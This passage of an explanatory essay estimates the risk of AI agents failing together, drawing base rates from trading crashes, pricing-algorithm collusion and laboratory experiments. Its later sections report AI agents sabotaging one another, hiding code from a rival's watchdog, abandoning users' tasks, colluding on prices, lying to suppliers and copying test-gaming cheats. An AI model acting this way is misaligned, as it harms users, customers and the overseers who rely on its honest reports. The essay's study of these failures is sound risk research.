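This result supports the view that interacting programs are fairly safe. If more automation had made markets much more fragile, breakdowns should have become more common, but they became less common. The finding does not conflict with the 18,520 small events, because Gao and Mizrach measured a different kind of failure. Other changes in the same years may also have made markets safer, so they haven't shown that automation caused the improvement. A similar comparison would be useful for AI agents. Human buyers and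 sellers also misunderstand each other and make bad deals, so a company deciding whether to connect its agent to a supplier's should consider whether agents do so more or less often than people.

### How long the first crash took

How long a system-wide crash took to happen depends on when automated trading became widespread. The E-mini has traded electronically since 1997, 13 years before the 2010 crash. The rules that pushed American stock exchanges to automate date from 2005, and the New York Stock Exchange launched its partly electronic market in October 2006, three and a half years before the crash. I would count from about 2006, because the E-mini was only one electronic product, not a whole market of fast programs.

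In April 2010, the lack of system-wide crashes of this kind in automated markets could have supported a strong argument from scarcity, but it could not rule out a crash in the near future, and one happened within weeks. The markets had run for more than four years, handling billions of shares a day, and according to Schapiro they had generally operated smoothly even at the peak of the financial crisis in 2008. But by the rule of three, 4.3 years without a crash puts the upper bound at about 0.7 crashes a year, or one every 17 months.

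The later history gives only a very imprecise estimate of the crash rate. If the 2010 crash is the only one that counts, there was one in the 20 years from 2006 to 2025. At the usual 95% confidence level, that is consistent with a true rate anywhere between one crash every 3.6 years and one every 790 years.

The choice of which events to count makes this worse. On October 15, 2014, prices of US government bonds swung sharply for a short time. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* quotes the official report, which found no single clear cause. Another severe disruption followed in August 2015. Including both would raise the count from one to three, and including other countries and markets would probably raise it further.

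Even so, the wait before the first trading crash helps us judge how reassuring the record of AI agents is. Agents that run on language models have been improving quickly for about two years. Suppose that if these agents are dangerous together, they cause a failure across many firms once every 4.3 years on average, which matches the wait for the first trading crash. The chance of seeing no such failure in two years is then e^(−2/4.3), or about 63%. If agents are fairly safe, the chance is close to 100%. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that agents are dangerous together should therefore lower it to about 39%.

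The true drop should be smaller, because trading programs from different firms interacted all day from the start, while AI agents from different companies still rarely do.

### Whether small failures predict large ones

Johnson and colleagues' data cover 18,520 small events and one system-wide crash. If this ratio were stable, regulators could predict large events by counting small ones. A company could do the same with minor mishaps between its agents.

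The monthly counts from Golub and colleagues cast doubt on a fixed ratio of small events to system-wide crashes. October 2008 had 2,919 small events, while May 2010, the month of the system-wide crash, had 491, the fewest of the four months they studied. If every small event had the same chance of growing into a system-wide crash, October 2008 would have been about six times as dangerous as May 2010, and the chance that the one crash in those four months would fall in May 2010 would have been only about 10%. A single crash is too little evidence to rule out a fixed ratio.

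Even in principle, the ratio of small to large events may be a poor guide to risk. A typical small event happens in one share on one exchange and lasts less than half a second. The 2010 crash spread from futures to shares and funds because traders linked those markets by buying in one and selling in another. We learn little about the strength of those links by counting price jumps in a single share. The ratio also depends on an arbitrary threshold for what counts as a small event. Lowering it from 0.8% to 0.4% would add many small events but no large ones.

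Small events can still be disastrous for someone. In March 2012 the exchange operator BATS began selling its own shares to the public, and sweep orders drove the price from $15.25 to a fraction of a cent within 1.5 seconds. BATS withdrew the offering the same day.

A log of minor AI agent mishaps shows what goes wrong and how often, but estimating the chance of a failure that spreads across many firms also requires knowing how the firms' agents depend on each other.

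### What circuit breakers changed

Markets have had circuit breakers, rules that stop trading when prices move too far, since the crash of 1987. On May 6, 2010, the market-wide breaker did not stop trading. The Dow fell as much as 9.16%, short of the breaker's 10% threshold. Even a 10% fall would not have been enough, because the threshold was 20% after 2:30 p.m.

In June 2010 the exchanges began to introduce circuit breakers for individual shares. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in it paused for at least five minutes. A single mistaken trade could trigger a pause, so from 2013 the exchanges phased in a more refined system, described in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017). Under this system, nobody may trade a share outside a band around its average price over the last five minutes. The band is normally 5% either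 way for large companies and 10% for most others. If offers stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes and then restarts with an auction.

Pauses under this system are common. In the summer of 2014, smaller companies and funds averaged 0.004 pauses per security per day, or about 27 a day across the market. After a pause, prices tended to return to the earlier band, which suggests that many pauses interrupted a brief shortage of buyers or sellers rather than a real change in the shares' value. However, Moise and Flaherty found no drop in cancelled trades, their measure of clear pricing errors, compared with the simpler circuit breakers.

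American markets opened sharply lower on August 24, 2015, after a sell-off in China. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 trading halts that day, roughly 50 times the normal number. Markets Media cites an estimate that about 85% of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which hold many shares but trade like a single one. According to The Trade, a preliminary SEC study found that trading rules and opening procedures had made the turmoil worse. Traders find it hard to value a fund when they cannot trade the shares inside it, so halting one share as a safeguard can disrupt trading in the funds that hold it. Moise and Flaherty cite earlier research in which a pause in one security was associated with higher trading costs in related ones.

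Economists disagree about whether circuit breakers help overall. Some find that they calm panics, while others find that traders rush to sell before an expected halt, which can trigger it sooner. Moise and Flaherty cite one study of American markets from 2009 to 2012 in which circuit breakers for individual shares reduced extreme price moves but made prices less accurate. The five-second pause in 2010 came just before the recovery, but we can't test whether prices would have recovered without it.

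Regulators added the main safeguards after disasters, and they still have to catch up when trading changes. The *LULD 2025 Annual Report*, from the LULD Plan, which runs the price bands, found no need to adjust them based on evidence from 2025, but the Plan was still working to introduce bands for overnight trading.

The safeguards also make the trading record harder to use as a base rate. If system-wide crashes have been rare since 2010, the programs may be fairly safe, or circuit breakers may be stopping trouble early. AI agents dealing with each other across the open internet have no circuit breakers, so the years after 2010 are a poor guide to them. The years before 2010 are a better match, although even then exchanges had more control over trading programs than anyone has over agents on the internet.

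### Where the comparison breaks down

A trading program can only place, change or cancel orders, so regulators can list in advance most of the ways it might go wrong. But AI agents can write to one another, install software and look for passwords. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have expected agents to use a store of software packages as a message board, so nobody designed a safeguard against it.

Exchanges also keep records in a common format, and the rules require them to report on how well the price bands work. The LULD Plan's *Reports/Studies* page lists public quarterly and annual reports. With these records, researchers can count events that lasted less than a second, even years later. No one collects comparable records of dealings between companies' AI agents.

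The exchange in Chicago could stop all E-mini trading at once, and after the crash officials could cancel the worst trades. Schapiro pointed out that cancellation took away the reward of people who had taken a large risk by buying while everyone else was selling. But canceling a trade made at an absurd price undoes most of the damage. OpenAI can't undo its agents' downloads of private code, though it can replace the passwords they stole from Hugging Face's systems.

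These differences suggest that failures among AI agents would be harder to contain than failures among trading programs. Other differences suggest they would be easier to contain. Programs that trade the same share all react to the same price, so a failure can spread to thousands of them almost instantly. Agents at different companies usually have no common signal like this, and they work slowly enough for people to intervene. The 2010 crash took minutes, whereas OpenAI's agents used their first message board for weeks.

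AI agents may also have better judgement than trading algorithms. Schapiro thought that a person would probably have stopped valuable shares from selling for a penny, whereas the programs just followed their instructions. An agent running on a language model could notice that the price was absurd and ask its owner what to do. But agents sometimes notice a problem and go ahead anyway, as did most of those that joined the attack on Hugging Face, which had recognised that it was wrong.

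Crashes are also a poor guide to collusion. Trading programs that learned to keep prices slightly too high would cause no sudden jump, so the searches for fast price changes would miss them. The history of pricing software is better evidence about that risk.

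## Pricing algorithms as a base rate

Airlines and hotels have used software to help set prices for decades, and online shops and petrol stations now do so too. One seller's program often reacts to prices another seller's program has just set. Economists worry that these programs could keep prices high, even if nobody designed them to. The history of pricing software gives some idea of how long programs can keep prices high before anyone proves it.

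### How two sellers can keep prices high without agreeing

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road, and each sets either a high or a low price every morning. The table shows what one station earns in a day.

| | Rival charges the high price | Rival charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| Station charges the high price | €1,000 | €200 |
| Station charges the low price | €1,500 | €600 |

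If the stations competed for only one day, each would earn more by charging the low price, whatever the other charged. So both would charge it, and each would earn €600.

But the stations compete every day. Suppose both follow a simple rule: charge the high price, but if the other station cuts its price, charge the low price for the next five days before trying the high one again. A station that undercuts its rival earns €1,500 on the first day and €600 on each of the next five, or €4,500 in total. It would have earned €6,000 by leaving its price alone. Undercutting loses money, so drivers keep paying the high price, even though the owners have never communicated.

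The rule works only if the rival reacts quickly. A station gains €500 for each day its price cut goes unanswered and loses €400 for each day of punishment. If the rival took a week to notice, the station would gain €3,500 and lose only €2,000 over five days of punishment, so undercutting would pay. If a program detected the cut within an hour, the gain would be about €20 at a station open around the clock. Software that monitors rivals' prices all day can therefore make high prices easier to sustain.

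High prices alone don't prove collusion in the economist's sense, which requires this kind of reward and punishment. Both owners might have underestimated how many drivers a lower price would attract. That mistake loses money, so an owner has a reason to replace a program that makes it, whereas a program that punishes undercutting increases its owner's profits.

### Programs that learned to punish

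Pricing programs can learn the punishment rule without anyone writing it into the software. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether programs competing in simulated markets would discover it by trial and error. The programs could not send messages and started with no knowledge of the market.

They used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. Each program could choose among 15 prices. The situation was the pair of prices that the two sellers had charged in the previous period, so there were 225 situations and 3,375 cells in the table. Each cell held an estimate of the profit, now and later, from charging a particular price in a particular situation. After each period, the program updated the cell it had just used:

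new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just made + δ × best estimate for the new situation)

The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest result gets. Calvano and colleagues set it to 0.15 in the version they examined most closely. The discount factor δ, normally 0.95, is how much a euro of profit in the next period is worth now. A program with a high δ can learn to give up some profit today to avoid a price war tomorrow.

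To fill in the table, a program also had to try prices that looked bad. It picked a random price with probability e^(−βt), where t is the number of periods so far and β is a small number. Every price was random at first, and in the version examined most closely, about 14% still were after 500,000 periods.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result by how far profits had moved from the competitive level towards what a single monopolist would earn:

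Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If the two petrol stations each earned €940 a day, Δ would be 85%, because €940 is 85% of the way from €600 to €1,000. The simulated sellers ended up between 70% and 90%, depending on the settings for learning and random exploration.

To find out what held prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in the next period. After a price war, both gradually raised their prices again, and in most cases the punishment was over within five to seven periods. The program forced to cut its price ended up worse off in more than 95% of cases, typically losing 3 to 4% of its discounted profits.

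Programs that could not remember past prices, and so could not punish a rival for undercutting them, ended up close to the competitive level. Programs that gave little weight to future profits did too. With δ at 0.35, Δ fell to 16%, and rounding in the list of permitted prices could account for most of that 16%. These comparisons are the best evidence that the other programs had learned to collude and were not just pricing badly.

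Collusion weakened when the market had more sellers or was less stable. Δ was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. When one seller entered and left at random, Δ fell below 60%, and undercutting became profitable in a sizeable share of cases.

### Whether real programs could learn this

The obvious objection is that the simulated programs took far too long to settle down, needing an average of 850,000 periods with mid-range settings. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that German petrol prices change about once an hour. At that pace, 850,000 periods would take 97 years, and the owner would lose money on random prices for much of that time.

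Calvano and colleagues accept that speed is an open issue but give reasons not to dismiss the result. Profits started to rise long before the programs had finished learning. Firms can also train a program in a simulation before they use it. Calvano and colleagues tested how much of that training would carry over by pairing trained programs with new opponents. Δ dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. The recovery would still take years at one price an hour, though other learning methods are much faster than Q-learning.

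The simulated markets were also very simple. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) observes that research on learning algorithms has dealt almost entirely with sellers who all use the same algorithm, and mostly with only two sellers. Whether sellers collude also depends on which algorithm they use. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) proves that certain algorithms never learn to collude, whereas *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning programs have a nonzero chance of getting stuck at high prices permanently. Firms rarely disclose what their software does, so we can't tell from theory which result applies to a real market.

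Even a full record of prices might not show whether pricing programs reached collusive prices by punishing each other or by mistake. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) describes a model in which the programs cannot punish each other, yet both sellers' prices repeatedly rise to collusive levels before competition returns. Though customers pay the same either way, the cause matters for a forecast, because better software should make fewer mistakes but might get better at punishing.

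### What happened at German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software that learns from data became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. Since August 2013, stations there have had to report every price change to the government in real time. The rule was meant to help drivers find cheap fuel, but it also gave researchers an almost complete record of prices and made it easy for each station's software to track rivals' prices.

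The record did not show which stations used the software, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred it from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Two of the four economists, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in a summary with the same title. The team measured how often a station changed its price in a day, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly its prices responded to the cost of crude oil and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures shifted most sharply within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the shifts came in the summer of 2017, when the software was spreading.

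Stations that buy new software may differ in other ways. For example, a keen manager might have raised profits without it. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted the software. Head offices often help to pay for new technology, and their decisions should depend little on who manages any one station.

By this method, adoption raised margins (the retail price minus the wholesale cost) by roughly 15% on average. But Assad and colleagues found no rise at stations without a local competitor. If the software had only become better at predicting when drivers would pay more, margins at those stations should have risen too.

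In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted algorithmic pricing. Clark and Ershov put the rise at almost 40%, compared with markets where no station adopted it. MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), a notice for a talk by Ershov, gives 30%. The exact size is uncertain, but both figures are large, and the pattern is what one would expect if the harm came from programs interacting.

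The stations' behaviour also resembled the two-station example. Where all stations had adopted pricing algorithms, a station became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Clark and Ershov compare this to a punishment strategy.

In a January 2021 draft of the study, Assad and colleagues reported that margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the software, and they took this delay as a sign that the programs were learning. A year contains 8,760 hours, about 1% of the periods that the simulated programs needed. If the German programs learned to collude, they learned roughly a hundred times faster. This is possible because the real software starts by training on past prices and sales, but such a large difference is also a reason to consider other explanations for the delay.

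Rival stations may have bought the same pricing software. Harrington (2024), an economist who studies collusion, writes that software from one company, a2i Systems, was widely adopted in Germany. Clark and Ershov could not observe which program each station used, and they know of no direct evidence that any station brand or software company acted anticompetitively. Their study therefore provides good evidence that widespread adoption weakened competition, but weaker evidence that separate programs learned to weaken it by themselves.

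### When rivals share one program

The best-known American case centres on software shared by landlords. RealPage, a Texas company, sells them a program that recommends rents. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that the program used competing landlords' private data to help them raise rents. According to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, the software included features to limit rent decreases, and RealPage hosted meetings at which competing property managers shared sensitive information.

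RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025, and MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reports that the court approved the settlement in May 2026. RealPage must stop using competitors' private data to recommend rents and stop training its models on data from active leases. Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025) reports that a monitor will watch the company for three years.

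Renters had begun their own lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 large landlords in late 2022. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court has approved settlements in that case too. The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing. The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, states that the court has not decided who is right, so the payments do not prove that the software raised rents.

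Even if every allegation were true, this would be a different kind of failure from the one in the simulations. When ten landlords give their private data to one program and follow its advice, the program can coordinate them much as the organiser of a cartel would, without learning how to punish anyone. The arrangement also leaves evidence such as contracts, data transfers and meetings, whereas Calvano's programs left only their prices and their code.

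RealPage therefore doesn't count as a multi-agent incident. The alleged harm came from one program with many customers, and the landlords, like the people behind the Chinese spying campaign, would have got what they wanted.

The legal difference helps explain why courts have rarely addressed independent programs. *Learning to Charge More* notes that all the American cases so far rest on some form of agreement. Clark and Ershov point out that in most countries, a firm that adopts pricing software on its own initiative breaks no competition law, even if the software colludes tacitly. Tacit collusion between separate programs could therefore be common without leading to any convictions.

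In 2025 California changed its antitrust law to make clear that firms can be guilty of price-fixing if they reach a common price through shared software, even without speaking to each other. *Gas giants use AI to raise prices, lawsuit says* (McGlinchy, 2026) describes an early test, which also concerns shared software. Three drivers are suing Kalibrate, which sells pricing software to petrol stations, and roughly a dozen other companies, including Walmart and 7-Eleven. They allege that stations upload private price data, which the software uses to recommend prices. Kalibrate denies the claims.

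### Three years from adoption to evidence

*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) dates the idea of algorithmic collusion to around 2015. In that year, more than a third of the vendors in a sample of best-selling items on Amazon already used automated pricing, according to a study that Calvano and colleagues cite. Researchers were aware of the danger but lacked evidence from a real market.

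| Date | What happened in Germany |
|---|---|
| Mid-2017 | Pricing software becomes widely available, and many stations appear to adopt it |
| About mid-2018 | Margins begin to rise in markets where all stations adopted in 2017 |
| July 2020 | A draft of the German study is public |
| 2024 | A journal publishes the final version |

In a July 2020 draft, Assad and colleagues described their work as the first empirical analysis of the question. Evidence therefore appeared about three years after the software spread and about two years after margins began to rise. Someone who trusted only published journal articles would have waited seven years from the software's spread.

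An economist who concluded in mid-2018 that the software was harmless, because there was no evidence of harm, would have been roughly right about its effects up to then, since margins had hardly moved. But she would have been wrong to expect the same over the next year, and by mid-2019 the software was already doing harm.

The lack of evidence should barely have affected her estimate. Suppose she started with a 50% estimate that the software was raising margins, and thought that if it was, there was a 10% chance that someone would have shown it by mid-2019. The probability of hearing nothing was then 90% if the software was raising margins and close to 100% if it was not. Two years without evidence should have lowered her estimate only to about 47%.

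She could have reached a very different answer by counting prices. A thousand stations that change their prices every hour make about 17.5 million price changes in two years. If she had treated each change as a trial without an incident, the rule of three would have put the upper bound on the risk at about one in six million. But nobody was checking those prices for collusion, and no single price could have revealed it. In the 2021 draft, the increase in two-station markets was 3.2 cents a litre, or €1.60 on a 50-litre tank. A driver could not distinguish that from the usual price swings.

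Drivers therefore had nothing to report, so an incident database would have recorded nothing. Economists found the harm only by comparing thousands of stations before and after adoption, which they could do because Germany had been storing every price for years. In *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* (2022), Assad and colleagues say the secrecy around pricing software is a key reason nobody had produced such evidence before.

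Partial adoption can also hide the danger of collusion. If each station has a 20% chance of adopting, independently of its neighbours, both will have adopted in only 4% of two-station markets. Average margins would hardly move, even if every pair of programs colluded. At 80% adoption, four times as high, programs could collude in 64% of these markets, sixteen times as many. Real adoption follows brands and regions, so these figures are only an illustration, but the same arithmetic applies to AI agents. While few companies use agents to negotiate, most of those agents will be dealing with people rather than with each other.

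If AI agents had begun to collude tacitly as soon as they started improving quickly in late 2024, and documenting it took as long as it did in Germany, we would not expect the first evidence until late 2027. The lack of such evidence in December 2026 should therefore lower the estimated risk very little.

Three years is only a rough guide to the delay, because it comes from a market where someone eventually found evidence of collusion and where the data were unusually good. Markets where collusion remains hidden don't have a measured delay yet, so the average could be much longer. But economists now know what to look for and have a method they can reuse, which should make later discoveries faster.

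### How much collusion pricing software has caused

Researchers have good evidence of an effect on prices in only a few markets, so we can't conclude that pricing programs usually collude. *Who Leads and Who Collects* calls the evidence that algorithms raise prices "now substantial", but its examples are limited to German petrol and some online retailing, including repricing patterns on Amazon that are consistent with tacit collusion.

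*Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) draws on detailed information about which Swedish petrol stations used which algorithm between 2021 and 2023, so it does not have to infer adoption from price changes. Only a few stations used AI. Their margins were somewhat lower on average, although they charged relatively high prices during the afternoon peak.

This result counts against the idea that AI pricing raises margins wherever it is used. It counts much less against the German finding that margins in small markets rose only if every station adopted AI pricing, because with only a handful of users in the whole country, two AI stations would seldom have competed directly. Friberg also found that simpler, rule-based programs were common, and that in markets with two stations they responded to price cuts faster than people did. Fast responses are part of any punishment strategy, but they can also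 result from ordinary competition.

Automation may raise some prices without any collusion. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, model sellers who update their prices at different speeds and use simple rules that respond to rivals. Prices can rise even though each seller is competing as well as it can. A shop that changes its prices once a week has little reason to cut them if it knows a faster rival will respond within the hour.

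Pricing software can also benefit customers. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the advocacy group American Antitrust Institute, summarises the case made by the software's defenders. There is some evidence that landlords who use it respond faster to the market, which can mean lower rents in a downturn. In some theoretical models, better demand forecasts also tempt cartel members to undercut each other.

This evidence can't be turned into a rate, such as one case of collusion per hundred automated markets, because nobody knows how many markets have pricing programs that react to one another. Economists also tend to study markets that look suspicious or have good data, so their sample isn't representative. The German study can show that the harm is possible outside a simulation and can stay hidden for years, but it can't show how common the harm is.

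Petrol is also an unusually easy product to collude on. Each station sells nearly the same thing, posts one public price and faces the same few rivals for years. A station can recognise a rival's price cut at once and has an obvious way to respond. Most tasks for AI agents are much more complicated. When two software suppliers bid for a contract, each offer may combine a price with a delivery date, a guarantee and technical support, and neither supplier sees the other's offer. Their agents would struggle to tell whether a rival had undercut them, let alone punish it.

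Changing partners would make coordination even harder. Calvano's trained programs lost most of their extra profit when they met a new opponent, because each pair had found its own way to coordinate. Agents that meet a new opponent every time would have little chance to do this.

Unlike the pricing programs, AI agents can send messages, and their language models have been trained on text about cartels, so they may not need hundreds of thousands of attempts to learn to collude. Agents that run on language models have colluded in laboratory pricing games. They may therefore raise margins sooner than the German pricing programs did, which took about a year. People needed two further years to find the effect in Germany, and may need longer with AI agents because most business deals leave no public record of prices.

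When a company connects its purchasing agent to suppliers, the main risk of tacit collusion is among the suppliers' sales agents. If those agents learned not to undercut one another, the company would receive several similar quotes, each a little too high, and its agent would correctly choose the cheapest. The company could notice the problem only by comparing the quotes with an outside benchmark, such as what it paid before the suppliers used agents, adjusted for changes in the suppliers' costs.

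## What laboratory experiments add

An economist who runs a simulated market knows the competitive price, unlike a company comparing its suppliers' quotes. She can also read every message and run the same situation hundreds of times, which removes two weaknesses of the field record, poor detection and low exposure. But an experiment can't show how often such a situation arises in ordinary use.

The two kinds of evidence fit together in one formula:

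incident rate = how often the triggering conditions arise × chance of failure when they do

Suppose agents work together in a million sessions a day, and one session in 10,000 gives two agents incompatible instructions. If half of those sessions fail, there are 50 failures a day. There would also be 50 a day if one session in 100 had incompatible instructions and only one in 200 of those failed. The field record would show the same 50 failures in both cases. An experiment that deliberately gives agents incompatible instructions could distinguish them, because the agents would fail in half of the runs in the first case and one in 200 in the second.

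The difference matters if the way people use agents changes. If every session involved incompatible instructions, agents that fail half the time would cause 500,000 failures a day, while agents that fail one time in 200 would cause 5,000.

### Agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment much like this example. Anthropic ran three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual computer, and asked each to rewrite a Python program on a fourth computer that all three could reach. Each copy had to use a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic watched each run for four hours and did 120 runs with each model.

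All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were deliberately obstructing them, and began to sabotage those agents. Agents disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that kept finding and stopping rivals' programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. One agent running on Opus 4.6 planned to disguise its program as a rival's so that the rival's watchdog would not stop it.

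How the fights ended depended on the model. In 98% of runs with Mythos 5, all three agents eventually agreed to a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models in the experiment, ended either with one agent locking the others out or without a settlement.

The 98% includes runs in which one Mythos 5 agent locked the others out and later restored their access, so it overstates how often the agents behave well. Mythos 5 failed in about 2% of runs if failure means a fight without a truce, but the share must be much higher if failure means any sabotage of another agent's work, since Anthropic saw sabotage consistently.

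A truce could also leave users with something they had not asked for. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest over which version of the program performed best, and the losers abandoned their users' tasks. The agent working in Rust, a language known for its speed, looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

Anthropic based this experiment on behaviour it had seen in real deployment, so the triggering conditions also arise outside the laboratory, but Anthropic does not say how often. The result probably applies best inside a single firm, where two departments might give their agents conflicting instructions on a shared system. Agents from different companies will rarely be able to close each other's accounts.

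### Agents that all make the same choice

Agents in other Anthropic experiments interfered with each other even though their goals didn't conflict, because they did the same thing at once. When 30 agents started building a game together, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". This did little harm, but the same tendency did more damage when agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

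Each agent's choice made some sense on its own, as with the assistants that book up every restaurant in town. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all run on Claude. The queue figures also come from a single run that Anthropic chose as an example, so they don't show how badly a typical run went.

Another Anthropic experiment measures the effect of interaction more cleanly. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, for example in hiring. The facts that all four agents knew pointed to the wrong option, and the facts that only one agent knew pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 runs, and groups running on other models in only 17 to 36%. Groups chose wrongly, even though their members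 together had all the information they needed, because agents either didn't mention what they alone knew or gave way once the others agreed.

Anthropic points out that groups of people make the same mistake. A company that replaces a hiring committee with four agents may therefore be no worse off, although it would do better with one well-informed agent.

### Sellers that nobody told to collude

Economists began testing language models as sellers well before agents were in wide use. In January 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two of them into the kind of simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used. They instructed each model, in everyday language, to maximise its firm's long-term profit. After each period, each model received both sellers' prices and its own sales figures. The models could not send messages and were not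 told that the rival was a program.

Prices soon settled well above the competitive level. The language models needed no training in the market, whereas the Q-learning programs had needed hundreds of thousands of periods to reach such prices.

Small differences in the wording of the instructions changed how high the sellers set their prices. One version repeated that long-term profit was what mattered, while another mentioned that a lower price could sell more units. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions, but sellers given the first earned close to a monopolist's profit. A manager could easily write either version without thinking about collusion.

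Fish and colleagues investigated why prices stayed high by rewinding a simulation to an earlier point and replacing the model's written reasoning with a passage from another run about avoiding starting a price war. The model then set substantially higher prices. Reasoning about avoiding price wars was therefore one cause of the high prices, as the theory of tacit collusion predicts. In an August 2026 revision, Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold for GPT-5.2 and for sellers that use different algorithms.

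Anthropic's pricing game had three to eight sellers with identical wholesale costs. When the sellers had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Matching prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because sellers with identical costs would also charge the same price if competition drove prices down to cost. The result from Fish and colleagues is more convincing because their market has a known competitive price.

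Rival firms can trigger this kind of failure without making a mistake, just by each asking a language model to set profitable prices. Fish and colleagues note that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace have already adopted pricing tools based on generative AI. How often the conditions for it arise will therefore depend mostly on how many direct competitors adopt such tools.

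### Cartels that came and went

Vending-Bench Arena shows how much the chance of failure can vary between models. Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, gives each of several models a simulated vending machine at the same location and a year to make as much money as possible. The models can email each other. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes a contest in which Claude Opus 4.6 arranged with a rival to fix the price of bottled water.

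According to Anderson, Anthropic traced the cartels and other misconduct to two kinds of training, one for running businesses and one for resisting hostile agents. He writes that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic trained Opus 4.8 without either. If so, developers can remove a tendency to collude, and a high failure rate in one model is a poor guide to the rate in the next. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, though less than earlier models had.

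Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes cartels returning in the next model it covered, and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares two later models.

| Claude model | Price-fixing in Andon Labs' simulated businesses |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Joined cartels, but less than earlier models |
| Fable 5 | Formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' internal business simulations |
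| Opus 5 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six arena games |
| Opus 5.5 | Considered and rejected collusion about 30 times and never took part |

The arena result for Opus 5.5 comes from only four games. A model that joined a cartel in half of its games would still have a one in 16 chance of joining none in four. The 30 or so refusals make luck a less likely explanation, but Opus 5.5 also faced different rivals from Opus 5, and those rivals did not collude either. Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers, inventing lower quotes to get discounts.

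Some of the cartels would have done customers little harm. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Counting every agreement as a failure therefore overstates how often prices stayed high.

These swings happened within months. A firm that tested its sales agent in spring and switched to a newer model in summer could not rely on the old result, even if both models came from the same company.

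### Whether agents copy each other's cheating

The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face had no comparison group, so it could not measure how much the message board itself changed agents' behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) included a comparison group for programming tasks. Its 17 experiments involved about 20,000 agents, a total that counts each agent once for every round it worked.

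Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One test accepted only a wrong answer, so every correct program would fail it. The instructions prohibited writing code aimed at particular tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code that returned the wrong answer just to pass.

Vaid found that only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that kept a record of everyone's code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

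Part of that gap could exist because some problems are easier to cheat on, which would make an agent and its teammates all more likely to cheat. To rule this out, Vaid wrote the record in advance and changed only its contents. Adding one accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1. So seeing another agent cheat successfully makes these models more likely to cheat. That supports the view that messages on OpenAI's board helped spread the attack, although copying a trick in a programming exercise is a much smaller step than breaking into a company.

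In teams where no cheat was in view, 44% of Luna agents cheated, compared with 7% of those working alone. The cause was a single sentence stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Thirty of 68 agents cheated when they worked alone with this sentence, while four of 68 did in teams without it. The chance of failure can depend heavily on a detail that few people would think to list as a triggering condition.

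Rejecting cheats did not fully stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 cheated. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass a test that no program can pass without cheating.

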